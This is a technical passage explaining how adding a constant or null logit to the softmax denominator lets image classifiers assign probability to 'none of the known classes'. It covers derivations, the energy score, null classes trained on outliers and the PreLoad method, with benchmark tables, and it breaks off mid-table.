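Padhy and colleagues explain why the distance version has the best calibration but the worst AUROC. It gives low confidence both to unknown images and to known images that it misclassifies. This helps calibration and helps avoid errors, since both kinds of prediction should get low confidence. AUROC, however, treats every known image as one the detector should accept, so low confidence on misclassified known images lowers the score.

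Sigmoids add no computing time. On ImageNet, plain sigmoids were as accurate as softmax and better calibrated on corrupted images, but the distance version was less accurate than softmax. Padhy and colleagues suspect that with 1,000 classes, each batch of training images contains too few examples of some classes to learn their centres well.

### What an even split can mean

All these methods except the sigmoids still produce probabilities that sum to one over the known classes. An output close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) might therefore come from an animal too blurred to identify or from a car. A sharper photograph would help the model classify the animal but not the car, which belongs to none of the known classes.

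Suppose a photograph has a 10% chance of showing one of the three animals, and if it does, there is a 90% chance that the animal is a cat. The correct probabilities for cat, dog and horse might then be 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005. These sum to 0.1, but softmax outputs always sum to 1, so rescaling or otherwise changing the logits can't produce them. Lowering the confidence to 1/3 would hide that cat is by far the most likely of the three, and would still overstate its probability.

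Some of the methods compute a separate quantity that can help identify unfamiliar inputs, such as the density in Bui and Liu's method. They suggest using the density alone to measure unfamiliarity, and the softmax without the density to measure uncertainty between classes. The density is a score that needs further calibration before it can be used as a probability of "none of these".

Sigmoids can produce the values 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005, but their outputs can also add up to more than 1. For the logits (4, 1, 0) they add up to 2.21, so subtracting the total from 1 does not in general give a valid probability that the photograph shows none of the animals.

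## Adding a constant to the softmax denominator

A softmax can leave some probability for "none of the known classes" if its denominator contains one more term. With a positive constant C, the probabilities become

p_k = exp(z_k) / (C + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

p_0 = C / (C + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here p_0 is the null probability, the probability that the input belongs to none of the K classes. Together with p_0, the known-class probabilities sum to 1, so their own total can be low but can't exceed 1, as it can with separate sigmoids. The constant C is the exponential of a null logit, b = ln C, so the formula is an ordinary softmax over K + 1 classes in which the null logit is the same for every input.

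With C = 1, the two photographs that the plain softmax could not tell apart get very different results:

| Logits | Formula | Cat | Dog | Horse | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | Plain softmax | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | |
| (4, 1, 0) | C = 1 | 0.920 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| (−2, −5, −6) | Plain softmax | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | |
| (−2, −5, −6) | C = 1 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.874 |

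The second photograph's lower logits now affect the probabilities, because the null logit stays at 0. The formula can also produce the probabilities 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 from the previous section, which no rescaled softmax can. With C = 1, the logits (−2.30, −5.19, −5.19) give these values and leave 0.9 for "none".

The results depend heavily on C:

| C | Null logit b | p_0 for (4, 1, 0) | p_0 for (−2, −5, −6) |
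|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.002 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.874 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.146 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.632 | 0.999 |

Adding 2.30 to every class logit has the same effect as dividing C by 10, so a value of C is meaningful only for the network that produces the logits. A later section covers how to choose C so that the probabilities are calibrated.

### Derivation from four requirements

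Nguyen, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How to Generalize Softmax*, show that this formula follows from a few general requirements. Their example is a self-driving car that matches each object in a new camera image to an object in the previous one. A car that has just entered the intersection matches none of them. They look for a formula that turns K scores into K + 1 probabilities and meets four requirements:

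- **Continuity.** A small change in the scores causes only a small change in the probabilities, since the scores come from imprecise measurements.
- **Permutation invariance.** Listing the classes in a different order reorders their probabilities in the same way and leaves p_0 unchanged.
- **Consistency.** Suppose some classes turn out to be impossible. Applying the formula to the remaining scores must give the same result as conditioning the original probabilities on the remaining options, which include "none".
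- **Non-triviality.** The null probability is always above zero.

The published statement of consistency leaves "none" out of the remaining options. Taken literally, this contradicts non-triviality, because if only one class remained, conditioning would give it probability 1 and "none" probability 0. The proof does include "none", so the error is only in the wording.

The proof has three steps:

1. Rule out every class except k. By consistency, the ratio p_k / p_0 must be the same as in a problem where k is the only class, so it depends on z_k alone.
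2. Swap two classes. By permutation invariance, this ratio must be the same function f for every class, so p_k = f(z_k) p_0.
3. Add up the probabilities. Since p_0 (1 + f(z_1) + … + f(z_K)) = 1, the null probability is 1 / (1 + f(z_1) + … + f(z_K)).

Non-triviality allows division by p_0, and the continuity requirement makes f continuous. However, f need not be exponential or even increasing. For example, f(z) = z² meets all four requirements but gives scores of −4 and 4 the same value.

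Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a fifth requirement, that the result must equal the ordinary softmax if the input certainly belongs to a known class. The ratio f(z_i) / f(z_j) must then equal exp(α z_i) / exp(α z_j) for all scores, so f(z) = c exp(α z) for some positive c. Dividing the numerator and denominator by c gives the formula with C = 1/c. Here α is an inverse temperature, equal to 1 in the formulas above.

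The proof assumes that the probabilities depend only on the K scores. It does not cover a null logit that the network computes from the input's features, so it gives no reason to prefer a constant to such a logit.

### Derivation from Bayes' theorem

Nguyen and colleagues also reach the formula through Bayes' theorem, which makes the probability of each hypothesis proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the observed scores. Let π_0 be the prior probability of "none". With no reason to favour any class, each of the K classes gets a prior of (1 − π_0)/K. The likelihood of the scores under class k is an increasing function F(z_k), the same for every class. Under "none", they see no reason to expect some scores more than others, so the likelihood is a constant c. The result is

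p_0 = c π_0 / (c π_0 + ((1 − π_0)/K) (F(z_1) + … + F(z_K)))

If F is the exponential function, dividing by (1 − π_0)/K gives the formula above, with

C = c × π_0 / ((1 − π_0)/K)

The published derivation omits π_0 from one formula and c from another, but the result should include both. The constant C therefore depends on how common unknown inputs are. With c = 1 and three classes, C is 0.33 if 10% of inputs are unknown and 3 if half are.

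C also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 10% unknown inputs, C is 111. This is compatible with the consistency requirement, under which C stays the same when classes drop out. Ruling out a class for a particular input leaves the ratio between the prior of "none" and the prior of each remaining class unchanged, whereas designing a classifier with more classes for the same stream of inputs alters it.

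Nguyen and colleagues note that the priors and likelihoods can also be estimated from data, which should give more accurate probabilities than assuming they are equal or constant. Estimating them for "none" requires examples of unknown inputs, which the next section discusses.

### The outside option and similar classes

Economists have long used the same formula to model which product a customer chooses. In a multinomial logit model, the utility of product k is a modeled part V_k plus a random part, and the customer picks the product with the highest utility. If the random parts are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are the softmax of the V_k. As Train (2009) recounts in *Logit*, Luce first derived this formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. McFadden completed the theory in 1974 by proving that the formula implies the extreme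 value distribution.

Customers can also buy nothing. The lecture notes *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* include this option as the "outside good". If its utility is 0, it adds 1 to the denominator. Suppose a shop sells two products with utilities 1 and 0. Their shares are 58% and 21%, and the other 21% of customers buy nothing. If higher prices lower both utilities by 1, the shares fall to 42% and 16%, and 42% buy nothing. Without the outside good, the model would predict no change in sales, because lowering both utilities by the same amount would leave the shares unchanged.

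Fitting such a model to sales figures requires knowing how many people bought nothing. Linqi Zhang points out in a paper on market size that researchers generally cannot observe these potential buyers, so they may mismeasure the market's size. If 300 people bought something, the share who bought nothing is 25% in a market of 400 people but 70% in a market of 1,000. Fitting the constant in a classifier raises the same problem, because an ordinary training set contains no inputs from unknown classes.

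Luce's axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, closely resembles the consistency requirement. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on any other options. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a text on choice theory, calls this too strong in many cases and gives the example of the red bus and the blue bus. If a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, the traveller should still take the car half the time. But the logit formula with equal utilities gives each option a probability of 1/3.

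Similar classes can distort the null probability in the same way. If a photograph gives "dog" a logit of 0 and C = 1, the null probability is 1/2. If "dog" is replaced with two similar-looking breeds, husky and malamute, each with a logit of 0, the null probability falls to 1/3, although the photograph is no more likely to show a dog. To keep it at 1/2, each breed's logit would have to be −ln 2, or about −0.69. Training with examples of "none" would push the logits towards this value, but ordinary training does not, because lowering both logits equally leaves the loss unchanged.

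The consistency requirement is doubtful because it requires the ratio of "dog" to "none" to depend only on the dog logit. Its other part, conditioning on the remaining options, is just how conditional probabilities work. Suppose two photographs both have a dog logit of 1, but the wolf logit is 4 in one and −4 in the other. With C = 1, the formula makes "dog" 2.7 times as likely as "none" in both cases. Even after we learn that neither animal is a wolf, the first photograph's resemblance to a wolf could still be evidence for a dog, or for an unlisted animal such as a fox.

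This is not a problem if the dog logit already accounts for everything in the photograph that bears on "dog" against "none". In that case, z_k − b equals ln(p_k / p_0), the log-odds of class k against "none", and the other logits add no further information. The consistency requirement is reasonable for such logits, but ordinary cross-entropy training fits only the differences z_i − z_j, which are the log-odds between pairs of known classes.

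### Whether a flat likelihood is plausible

The Bayesian derivation assumes that when the answer is "none", a logit of −50 is as likely as a logit of 5. This can only hold within a limited range, because a constant density over all numbers would have an infinite total. Real networks are also unlikely to spread their logits evenly over such a range for unknown inputs.

The formula can be correct without this assumption because it depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods. Suppose the cat logit z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for cats but 0 for unknown inputs, while the other logits behave the same way in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then exp(z − 0.5), which is exponential in the logit, as the formula requires. If "cat" and "none" have equal priors, C is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, although neither distribution is flat. But if the two distributions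 have different spreads, the log-odds are quadratic in the logit, as in the example from Berta and colleagues, and no constant gives the correct probabilities.

Another interpretation assumes a flat density over the inputs themselves, such as all possible images. It starts from an observation by Grathwohl and colleagues, which *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (2021) describes. The sum of the exponentiated logits, divided by an unknown constant Z, can be read as the probability density of the input:

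p(x) = (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) / Z

The null probability is then (C/Z) / (C/Z + p(x)). This is Bayes' theorem for deciding whether x comes from the known data or from uniform noise, in which every combination of pixel values is equally likely.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by their true density gives the same order as an optimal detector trained to tell known data from uniform noise. They argue that such a detector should not be expected to provide much useful information about images of other classes. Photographs of a car and a cat both look very different from noise, so even a perfect density estimate could fail to separate them.

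Ordinary training does not guarantee that the sum of the exponentiated logits is a density, because shifting all of an input's logits by the same amount changes p(x) but not the loss.

### The null probability as a sigmoid

Let L be the log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class logits. The denominator is then exp(b) + exp(L), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(b) gives

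p_0 = exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(L)) = 1 / (1 + exp(L − b)) = sigmoid(b − L)

For a known class, multiplying and dividing by exp(L) gives

p_k = (exp(z_k) / exp(L)) × (exp(L) / (exp(b) + exp(L))) = softmax_k × sigmoid(L − b)

Adding the constant therefore multiplies each class's plain softmax probability by the same factor. For the logits (4, 1, 0), L is 4.07. With b = 0, the factor is 0.983 and the probability of "cat" is 0.936 × 0.983 = 0.920. For (−2, −5, −6) and the same b, L is −1.93, the factor is 0.126 and the probability of "cat" is 0.118. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for attention weights, which a later section covers.

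The factor sigmoid(L − b) corresponds to the missing term in an earlier section, the probability that the input belongs to one of the known classes. How well it estimates that probability depends on how L behaves on unknown inputs. Adding the constant never changes the order of the known classes, so it cannot correct the prediction when the network mistakes a cat for a dog.

Adding a constant also does not solve the problem of inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, if any logit keeps rising along a ray, L grows without limit and the null probability tends to 0. If all the logits keep falling, the null probability tends to 1. The theorem of Hein and colleagues allows both cases.

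### Ranking by the energy score

The null probability falls as L rises, whatever the value of b. Ranking inputs by p_0 is therefore the same as ranking them by L. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed this ranking for detecting unknown inputs. Their energy score at temperature 1 is

E(x) = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) = −L

The detector treats an input with high energy as unknown and accepts an input if L exceeds a threshold. This threshold plays the same role as b, because the null probability is below 1/2 exactly when L is above b. Changing C cannot improve the AUROC or FPR95 of a detector based on p_0, since both depend only on the order of the scores.

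Liu and colleagues compare energy with softmax confidence through the identity ln(confidence) = z_max − L, where z_max is the largest logit and L is the log of the softmax denominator. Both z_max and L tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between known and unknown inputs. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a known image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The values of L were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to separate.

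The next table shows their results in percent for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, without any retraining.

| Unknown images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 52.2 | 27.6 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| iSUN scenes | 56.0 | 33.7 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Places365 scenes | 59.5 | 40.1 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
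| House numbers | 48.5 | 35.6 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Average | 51.0 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 91.9 |

The energy score had a lower FPR95 on all six sets, but its AUROC was only one point higher on average and was lower on house numbers and textures. Its advantage therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold.

p_0 can rank inputs well and still be a poor probability. In the house-number example, C = 1 gives a null probability of about 0.00001 for the known image and 0.0008 for the unknown one, so both would count as almost certainly known. Raising C to about 8,100 (b = 9) changes these values to 0.10 and 0.87.

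We should expect such large values of L after ordinary training. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training examples, which raises L. The loss does not directly favour a high L, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. But gradient descent tends to raise the correct logit and lower the others by the same total amount. If the average logit stays near zero, the network can become confident only by raising its largest logit, which also raises L. For example, the logits (0, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.33 and an L of 1.10, while (4, −2, −2) give 0.995 and 4.00.

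If the average logit is exactly zero, L cannot fall below ln K, so C = 1 gives a null probability of at most 1/(K + 1), or about 9% for ten classes, however unfamiliar the input. The logits are more likely to all be well below zero, as in (−2, −5, −6), when the training data include examples of "none".

### When the null class comes out on top

The null class has the highest probability exactly when b exceeds the largest class logit, because all K + 1 probabilities have the same denominator. This rule is a threshold on z_max, while requiring p_0 to exceed 1/2 is a threshold on L. Since L lies between z_max and z_max + ln K, the two rules can give different results.

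Suppose C = 1 and all three animals have a logit of −0.1. The null probability is 0.27 and each animal has a probability of 0.24. "None" is the most likely single option, although the photograph has a 73% chance of showing one of the animals. With 1,000 classes at the same logit, "none" would still be the most likely option, with a probability of only 0.0011. A system that needs to know whether an input is familiar should therefore use p_0 itself rather than check whether the null class has the highest probability.

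A third score is the highest probability among the known classes. It equals exp(z_max) / (C + exp(L)), so its ranking of inputs does depend on C. When C is close to zero, the score ranks inputs by softmax confidence. When C is much larger than exp(L), the denominator is nearly constant, so the score ranks inputs by their largest logit.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents energy scores as a response to overconfidence in softmax and raw logit scores. The bound on L limits how much replacing the largest logit with energy can help. With ten classes, the two scores differ by at most 2.30, and they are almost equal when one logit is far above the rest.

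### A fixed zero in coreference resolution

Language researchers used the same denominator term to represent "none" several years before these derivations. They were working on coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and "it". In *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, Lee, He and colleagues (2017) trained a network to choose an antecedent for each span of words, meaning an earlier span that refers to the same thing. The network can also choose a dummy antecedent, which means that the span either refers to nothing or is the first mention of something.

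The score for linking span i to an earlier span j has three parts:

s(i, j) = m_i + m_j + a_ij

The first two measure how likely each span is to be a mention of something, and a_ij measures how well the two match. The dummy always has a score of 0, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The network therefore links the span to the highest-scoring candidate if any candidate's score is positive, and to nothing if they are all negative. This is the rule b > z_max with b = 0.

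The term m_i is the same for every candidate antecedent, so it would cancel in a plain softmax, but here it affects the probabilities because the dummy's score is fixed at zero. Suppose the other two terms add up to 1 for one candidate and −1 for another. If m_i is 2, the scores are 3 and 1, and the dummy's probability is 0.04. If m_i is −4, the scores are −3 and −5, and the dummy's probability rises to 0.95. In both cases, the first candidate has 88% of the probability that goes to real antecedents.

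Lee and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the dummy's score:

- It removes a redundant degree of freedom. Each link score contains two mention scores, so raising the dummy's score by 1 would have the same effect as lowering every span's mention score by 0.5.
- It limits the damage from pruning. To save computation, the network discards most spans before it compares them, and it sometimes discards the correct antecedent. The dummy then becomes the training target by mistake. With a fixed score, training can lower the scores of the wrong candidates but cannot raise the dummy's.

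The network reached an average F1, which combines precision and recall, of 67.2% on a standard test set, compared with 65.7% for the best earlier system. The gain comes from the whole design, so it does not show how much the fixed zero contributes. *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution Revisited* (2021) later kept the dummy's score at 0 as well.

### A trainable bias for unanswerable questions

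*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) made the null logit trainable. The paper's system extracts facts by asking questions about a sentence, such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" The network it builds on computes one softmax over the words for the start of the answer and another for the end, so it always returns an answer. Levy and colleagues appended the same trainable number b to both lists of scores. The probability of "no answer" is the product of the two softmaxes' null probabilities.

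The denominators cancel when the system compares this product with the probability of the best answer, so the system gives no answer when 2b exceeds the highest sum of a start score and an end score. Levy and colleagues describe b as a learned threshold that makes the network sensitive to the absolute values of its scores.

Multiplying the null probabilities for the answer's start and end can understate the probability that the question has no answer. If each is 0.6, "no answer" gets only 0.36, and another 0.48 goes to impossible combinations in which the answer has a start but no end, or an end but no start.

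To train b, Levy and colleagues made more than 2 million unanswerable questions by pairing a question about a person or thing with a sentence that states a different fact about the same subject. They trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The system reached an F1 of about 90% on new people and things, but only 41% on kinds of fact absent from training.

Levy and colleagues also examined 40 unanswerable questions about such new kinds of fact. For 14 of them, the sentence contained a wrong answer of the right type, such as the name of John McCain's running mate when the question asked about his wife. The system wrongly answered 2 of these 14 and 1 of the other 26. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a learned threshold is less reliable when the text contains something resembling an answer.

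## Training a null class on outlier examples

Levy and colleagues trained their "no answer" score on millions of unanswerable questions. An image classifier with a null logit also needs training examples that belong to none of the known classes, because training on the known classes alone drives its null probability towards zero.

### What known examples do to the null probability

With a null logit b in the denominator, the cross-entropy on a photograph of class y is

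−ln p_y = −z_y + ln(exp(b) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

As in a plain softmax, the derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. But the known-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_0, so these derivatives add up to −p_0 instead of zero. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each step raises the sum of the logits in proportion to p_0.

Suppose the photograph with logits (−2, −5, −6) does show a cat. With b = 0, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.882, 0.006 and 0.002, which add up to −0.874. The derivative with respect to b is p_0, or 0.874, so training lowers b if b is trainable.

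The loss also splits into two parts:

−ln p_y = −ln softmax_y + ln(1 + exp(b − L))

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second part falls whenever L rises or b falls, and it approaches zero only as p_0 does. For photographs of known classes, it therefore always pushes L up and b down.

The push weakens as p_0 shrinks, so p_0 falls gradually. If L is fixed and only b changes, p_0 falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. With a step size of 0.1, p_0 falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after 100,000.

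p_0 would be useful if the network raised L for familiar photographs and left it low for all others, but the training data contain no others, so the loss does not penalize a high L on them. Lowering b reduces p_0 on every input. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may stop this decline early, but the remaining p_0 then depends on the strength of the penalty.

### Adding outliers as one more class

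Outliers are training examples with the label "none". Their loss is −ln p_0, whose derivative is p_k for the logit of each known class and p_0 − 1 for the null logit b. Each training step therefore lowers all the class logits and raises b. If a photograph of a car has the class logits (4, 1, 0) and b = 0, the derivatives are 0.920, 0.046 and 0.017 for the classes and −0.983 for b. The step lowers the cat logit, which is the highest of the three, more than the other two.

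The two pushes on b balance when the derivative with respect to b averages zero over the training data, which happens when the average null probability equals the share of outliers in that data. A later section explains how this affects calibration when outliers are more or less common in use than in training.

The usual design gives the network K + 1 outputs and trains them with ordinary cross-entropy. The null logit then depends on the input through its own weights, z_0 = w_0 · h + b_0, where h is the feature vector. A network with the constant C = 1 and suitable weights can produce exactly the same probabilities, because subtracting z_0 from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and fixes the null logit at zero, and the differences z_k − z_0 are still linear in the features. Any difference in the trained network's behavior therefore comes from the outlier examples rather than the additional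 output.

Several groups have used this design for different reasons. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune retrained networks with an extra class for fooling images, which are unrecognisable pictures that a network classifies with high confidence. In 2017, Xiang Zhang and Yann LeCun trained a "None" class on unlabelled images to improve accuracy on the known classes. In 2021, Thulasidasan and colleagues recommended such a class as a baseline for OOD detection, with its probability as the detection score. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also adapted the idea to OOD detection in 2022, using outliers from which they had removed any overlap with the known classes.

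### What an ideal null class computes

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what such a network would output if it minimised its loss perfectly. Let p(in | x) be the probability that a training input x is a known example rather than an outlier. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, the ideal outputs are the true probabilities in the training mixture:

p_0 = 1 − p(in | x)

p_k = p(in | x) × p(k | x, in)

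The second line has the same form as the product of softmax_k and sigmoid(L − b) in the previous section. Training on outliers gives the sigmoid factor a definite target, which is the probability that the input comes from the known data rather than from the training outliers. These outliers are only a sample of the other inputs the classifier might encounter.

A detector can compute three scores from these outputs, and a higher score means a more familiar input:

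- **1 − p_0**, which equals p(in | x).
- **The largest p_k**, which equals p(in | x) times the largest p(k | x, in).
- **The largest p_k plus p_0/K**, which shares the null probability equally among the known classes.

The third score matters because outlier exposure arrives at it by another route. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, keeps K outputs and trains the network to give every known class a probability of 1/K on outliers:

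loss = average of −ln p_y over known examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k over outliers

Suppose λ matches the ratio of outliers to known examples in the mixture. For a given input, the expected loss is then proportional to the cross-entropy against the target

t_k = p(in | x) p(k | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x))/K

These targets add up to 1, so the ideal network outputs t_k, and its confidence is the third score. The next table uses invented probabilities to compare the scores for a classifier of cats, dogs and horses.

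| Photograph | 1 − p_0 | Largest p(k given x, in) | Largest p_k | Largest p_k + p_0/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Blurred animal | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Fox that resembles a dog | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Cushion shaped like a cat | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Only 1 − p_0 ranks the blurred animal above both the fox and the cushion. The largest p_k ranks it below the fox, and the third score ranks it below both. If the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, 1 − p_0 is the optimal score. The other two scores also depend on the classifier's uncertainty between known classes, which can help when p_0 is wrong about a new kind of outlier.

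Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which outlier exposure must fail. A classifier has to identify which of K countries issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is common to all. If a photograph shows the common side, the correct answer is a probability of 1/K for each country. Outlier exposure with poker chips as outliers trains the classifier to give the same answer for chips, so its confidence is 1/K for both. A null class can easily separate them, because its probability is near 0 for a coin and near 1 for a chip.

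Fine-tuning the energy score, which Liu and colleagues also proposed, is equivalent to the first score. It pushes known inputs below an energy m_in and outliers above a higher energy m_out. At the optimum, the energy is a weighted average of the two:

E(x) = p(in | x) m_in + (1 − p(in | x)) m_out

Ranking by this energy is the same as ranking by p(in | x), even though the network has no null output.

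### Results with the same training procedure

To compare the methods fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same type of Wide ResNet on the same schedule for each. Their outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of almost 9 million photographs, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR images. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by its FPR95 values, all in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Tiny Images is a collection of 80 million small pictures.

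| Method and score | Accuracy | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | Mean of 7 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, confidence | 95.2 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 95.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 15.2 |
| Null class, 1 − p_0 | 95.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 18.8 |
| Null class, largest p_k | 95.2 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 55.2 | 44.6 | 16.5 |
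| Null class, largest p_k + p_0/K | 95.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 55.2 | 44.7 | 16.6 |

Training on outliers cut the average error by about two thirds without lowering accuracy. Much of the improvement came from easy cases such as classroom photographs and two kinds of noise, on which every outlier-trained network in the table had an FPR95 below 3%. On CIFAR-100, the best of these networks still accepted more than half of the unknown images.

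With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 67.6% for the plain classifier, 35.0% for outlier exposure, 31.1% for 1 − p_0 and 33.3% for the largest p_k. The null probability did best on average because it was much better at detecting house numbers, with an FPR95 of 11.6% compared with 37.1% for the largest p_k.

The small differences between methods did not persist across experiments. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with Tiny Images as the outliers, and again with nine groups of ImageNet animals as the known classes and the other ImageNet classes as outliers. Over all five settings, FPR95 averaged 60.8% for plain classifiers, 19.5% for outlier exposure and 19.3% to 19.6% for the three null-class scores. They recommend the largest p_k as the safest choice when little is known about future outliers.

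They also tested whether the classifier and the outlier detector work better when they share a network. With separate networks, combining the two outputs gave an FPR95 of 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100. With one shared network and two separate losses, the figures were 16.1% and 33.1%. The shared version's detector can also learn from known images without class labels. When only 10% of the known images had labels, the shared version did better than outlier exposure.

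### Why the null probability misses similar images

The CIFAR-10 classifier with a null class was trained on millions of outliers, but its null probability was worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images than the confidence of a plain classifier trained without outliers. Using the null probability, 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images were wrongly accepted, compared with 60.4% using the plain classifier's confidence.

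The null probability estimates how likely an image is to come from OpenImages rather than CIFAR-10, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to show no known class. On new OpenImages photographs, its FPR95 was 0.05%, so the network had learned to separate the two collections almost perfectly. It may have relied partly on features unrelated to the objects in the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a network can recognize outliers merely because they were resized by a different method. It can then reach almost zero loss without learning anything that helps with other outliers.

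CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, so a CIFAR-100 photograph looks broadly like the known images and may get a low null probability, whatever it shows. But if the object doesn't closely resemble any of the ten known classes, the largest known-class probability may still be low. This probably explains why including that probability reduced the FPR95 from 72.0% to 55.2%.

Two further results support this explanation. A separate network trained only to tell CIFAR-100 from OpenImages had an AUROC of 50.1% when the unknown images came from CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and used the rest as training outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier, the null probability's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 24.8%. CIFAR-100 was then a familiar kind of outlier because it came from the same source as the training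 outliers.

The problem was worse in the opposite direction. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and OpenImages as the outliers, a detector using the null probability accepted 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.6% for plain confidence. Including the class probabilities reduced this to 84.5%, and outlier exposure gave 84.6%. Every method trained on these outliers detected this near-OOD set less well than the plain classifier.

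### Far from every training example

Outlier training also doesn't ensure a high null probability far from the data, because the outliers are ordinary images and don't include inputs with much larger values. Hein and colleagues' argument about rays still applies to a ReLU network with K + 1 linear outputs, because each logit eventually becomes linear along a ray. The null probability tends to 1 if the null logit has the largest slope, and to 0 if a class logit does.

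Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, propose a null logit that outgrows the others. Their method, PreLoad, keeps the usual linear logits for the known classes but computes the null logit from the squares of the features:

z_0 = w_1 h_1² + … + w_d h_d² + b_0

Here h_1 to h_d are the features that enter the last layer. Every weight must be positive, so the null logit rises when any feature moves far from zero in either direction.

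Suppose a classifier has one feature, h, and one known class with the logit 2h. The table compares a linear null logit, h − 5, with a quadratic one, 0.1h² − 5.

| h | Class logit | Linear null logit | p_0, linear | Quadratic null logit | p_0, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.000 | −2.5 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | 0.000 | 35 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 50 | 20 | 0.000 | 57.5 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 200 | 95 | 0.000 | 995 | 1.000 |

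With either null logit, the network is confident at h = 5, near the data. As h increases, the quadratic null logit overtakes the class logit at about h = 22, while the linear one falls further behind.

Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class can have a probability that tends to 1 along a ray. The proof holds for any network that computes the features, as long as the last layer's weights are finite:

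1. For the probability of class k to tend to 1, z_k must exceed every other logit by a margin that grows without limit, including the null logit.
2. If z_k itself grows without limit, so must the features, because z_k is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The weighted sum of their squares then grows faster than z_k, so the null logit overtakes it.
3. If z_k does not grow without limit, the null logit would have to fall without limit. It cannot, because it is never below b_0.

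This result rules out a limit of exactly 1 but not a limit of 0.99. For example, if the features stop changing along the ray, the confidence stops changing too.

A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee for ReLU networks, that the null probability tends to 1 along almost every ray. Once the ray enters its last linear region, each feature changes linearly with distance, so the class logits grow at most linearly, while the null logit grows quadratically. The theorem assumes that no two features have the same slope along the ray, which ensures that at least one of them keeps growing. Real networks can easily violate this condition as written, because inactive ReLU features all have a slope of zero, but the argument only needs one growing feature.

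Neither theorem gives the distance beyond which the null class dominates. That distance depends on the trained weights, and a small weight on a squared feature can leave a wide area where the network is still overconfident.

### PreLoad on extreme and ordinary inputs

Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images as outliers to train PreLoad and the other outlier-based methods. They created two kinds of distant input, one by multiplying an image of random noise by 10,000 and the other by moving a noise image a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent over five training runs.

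| Known classes | Distant inputs | Plain | Outlier exposure | Linear null class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
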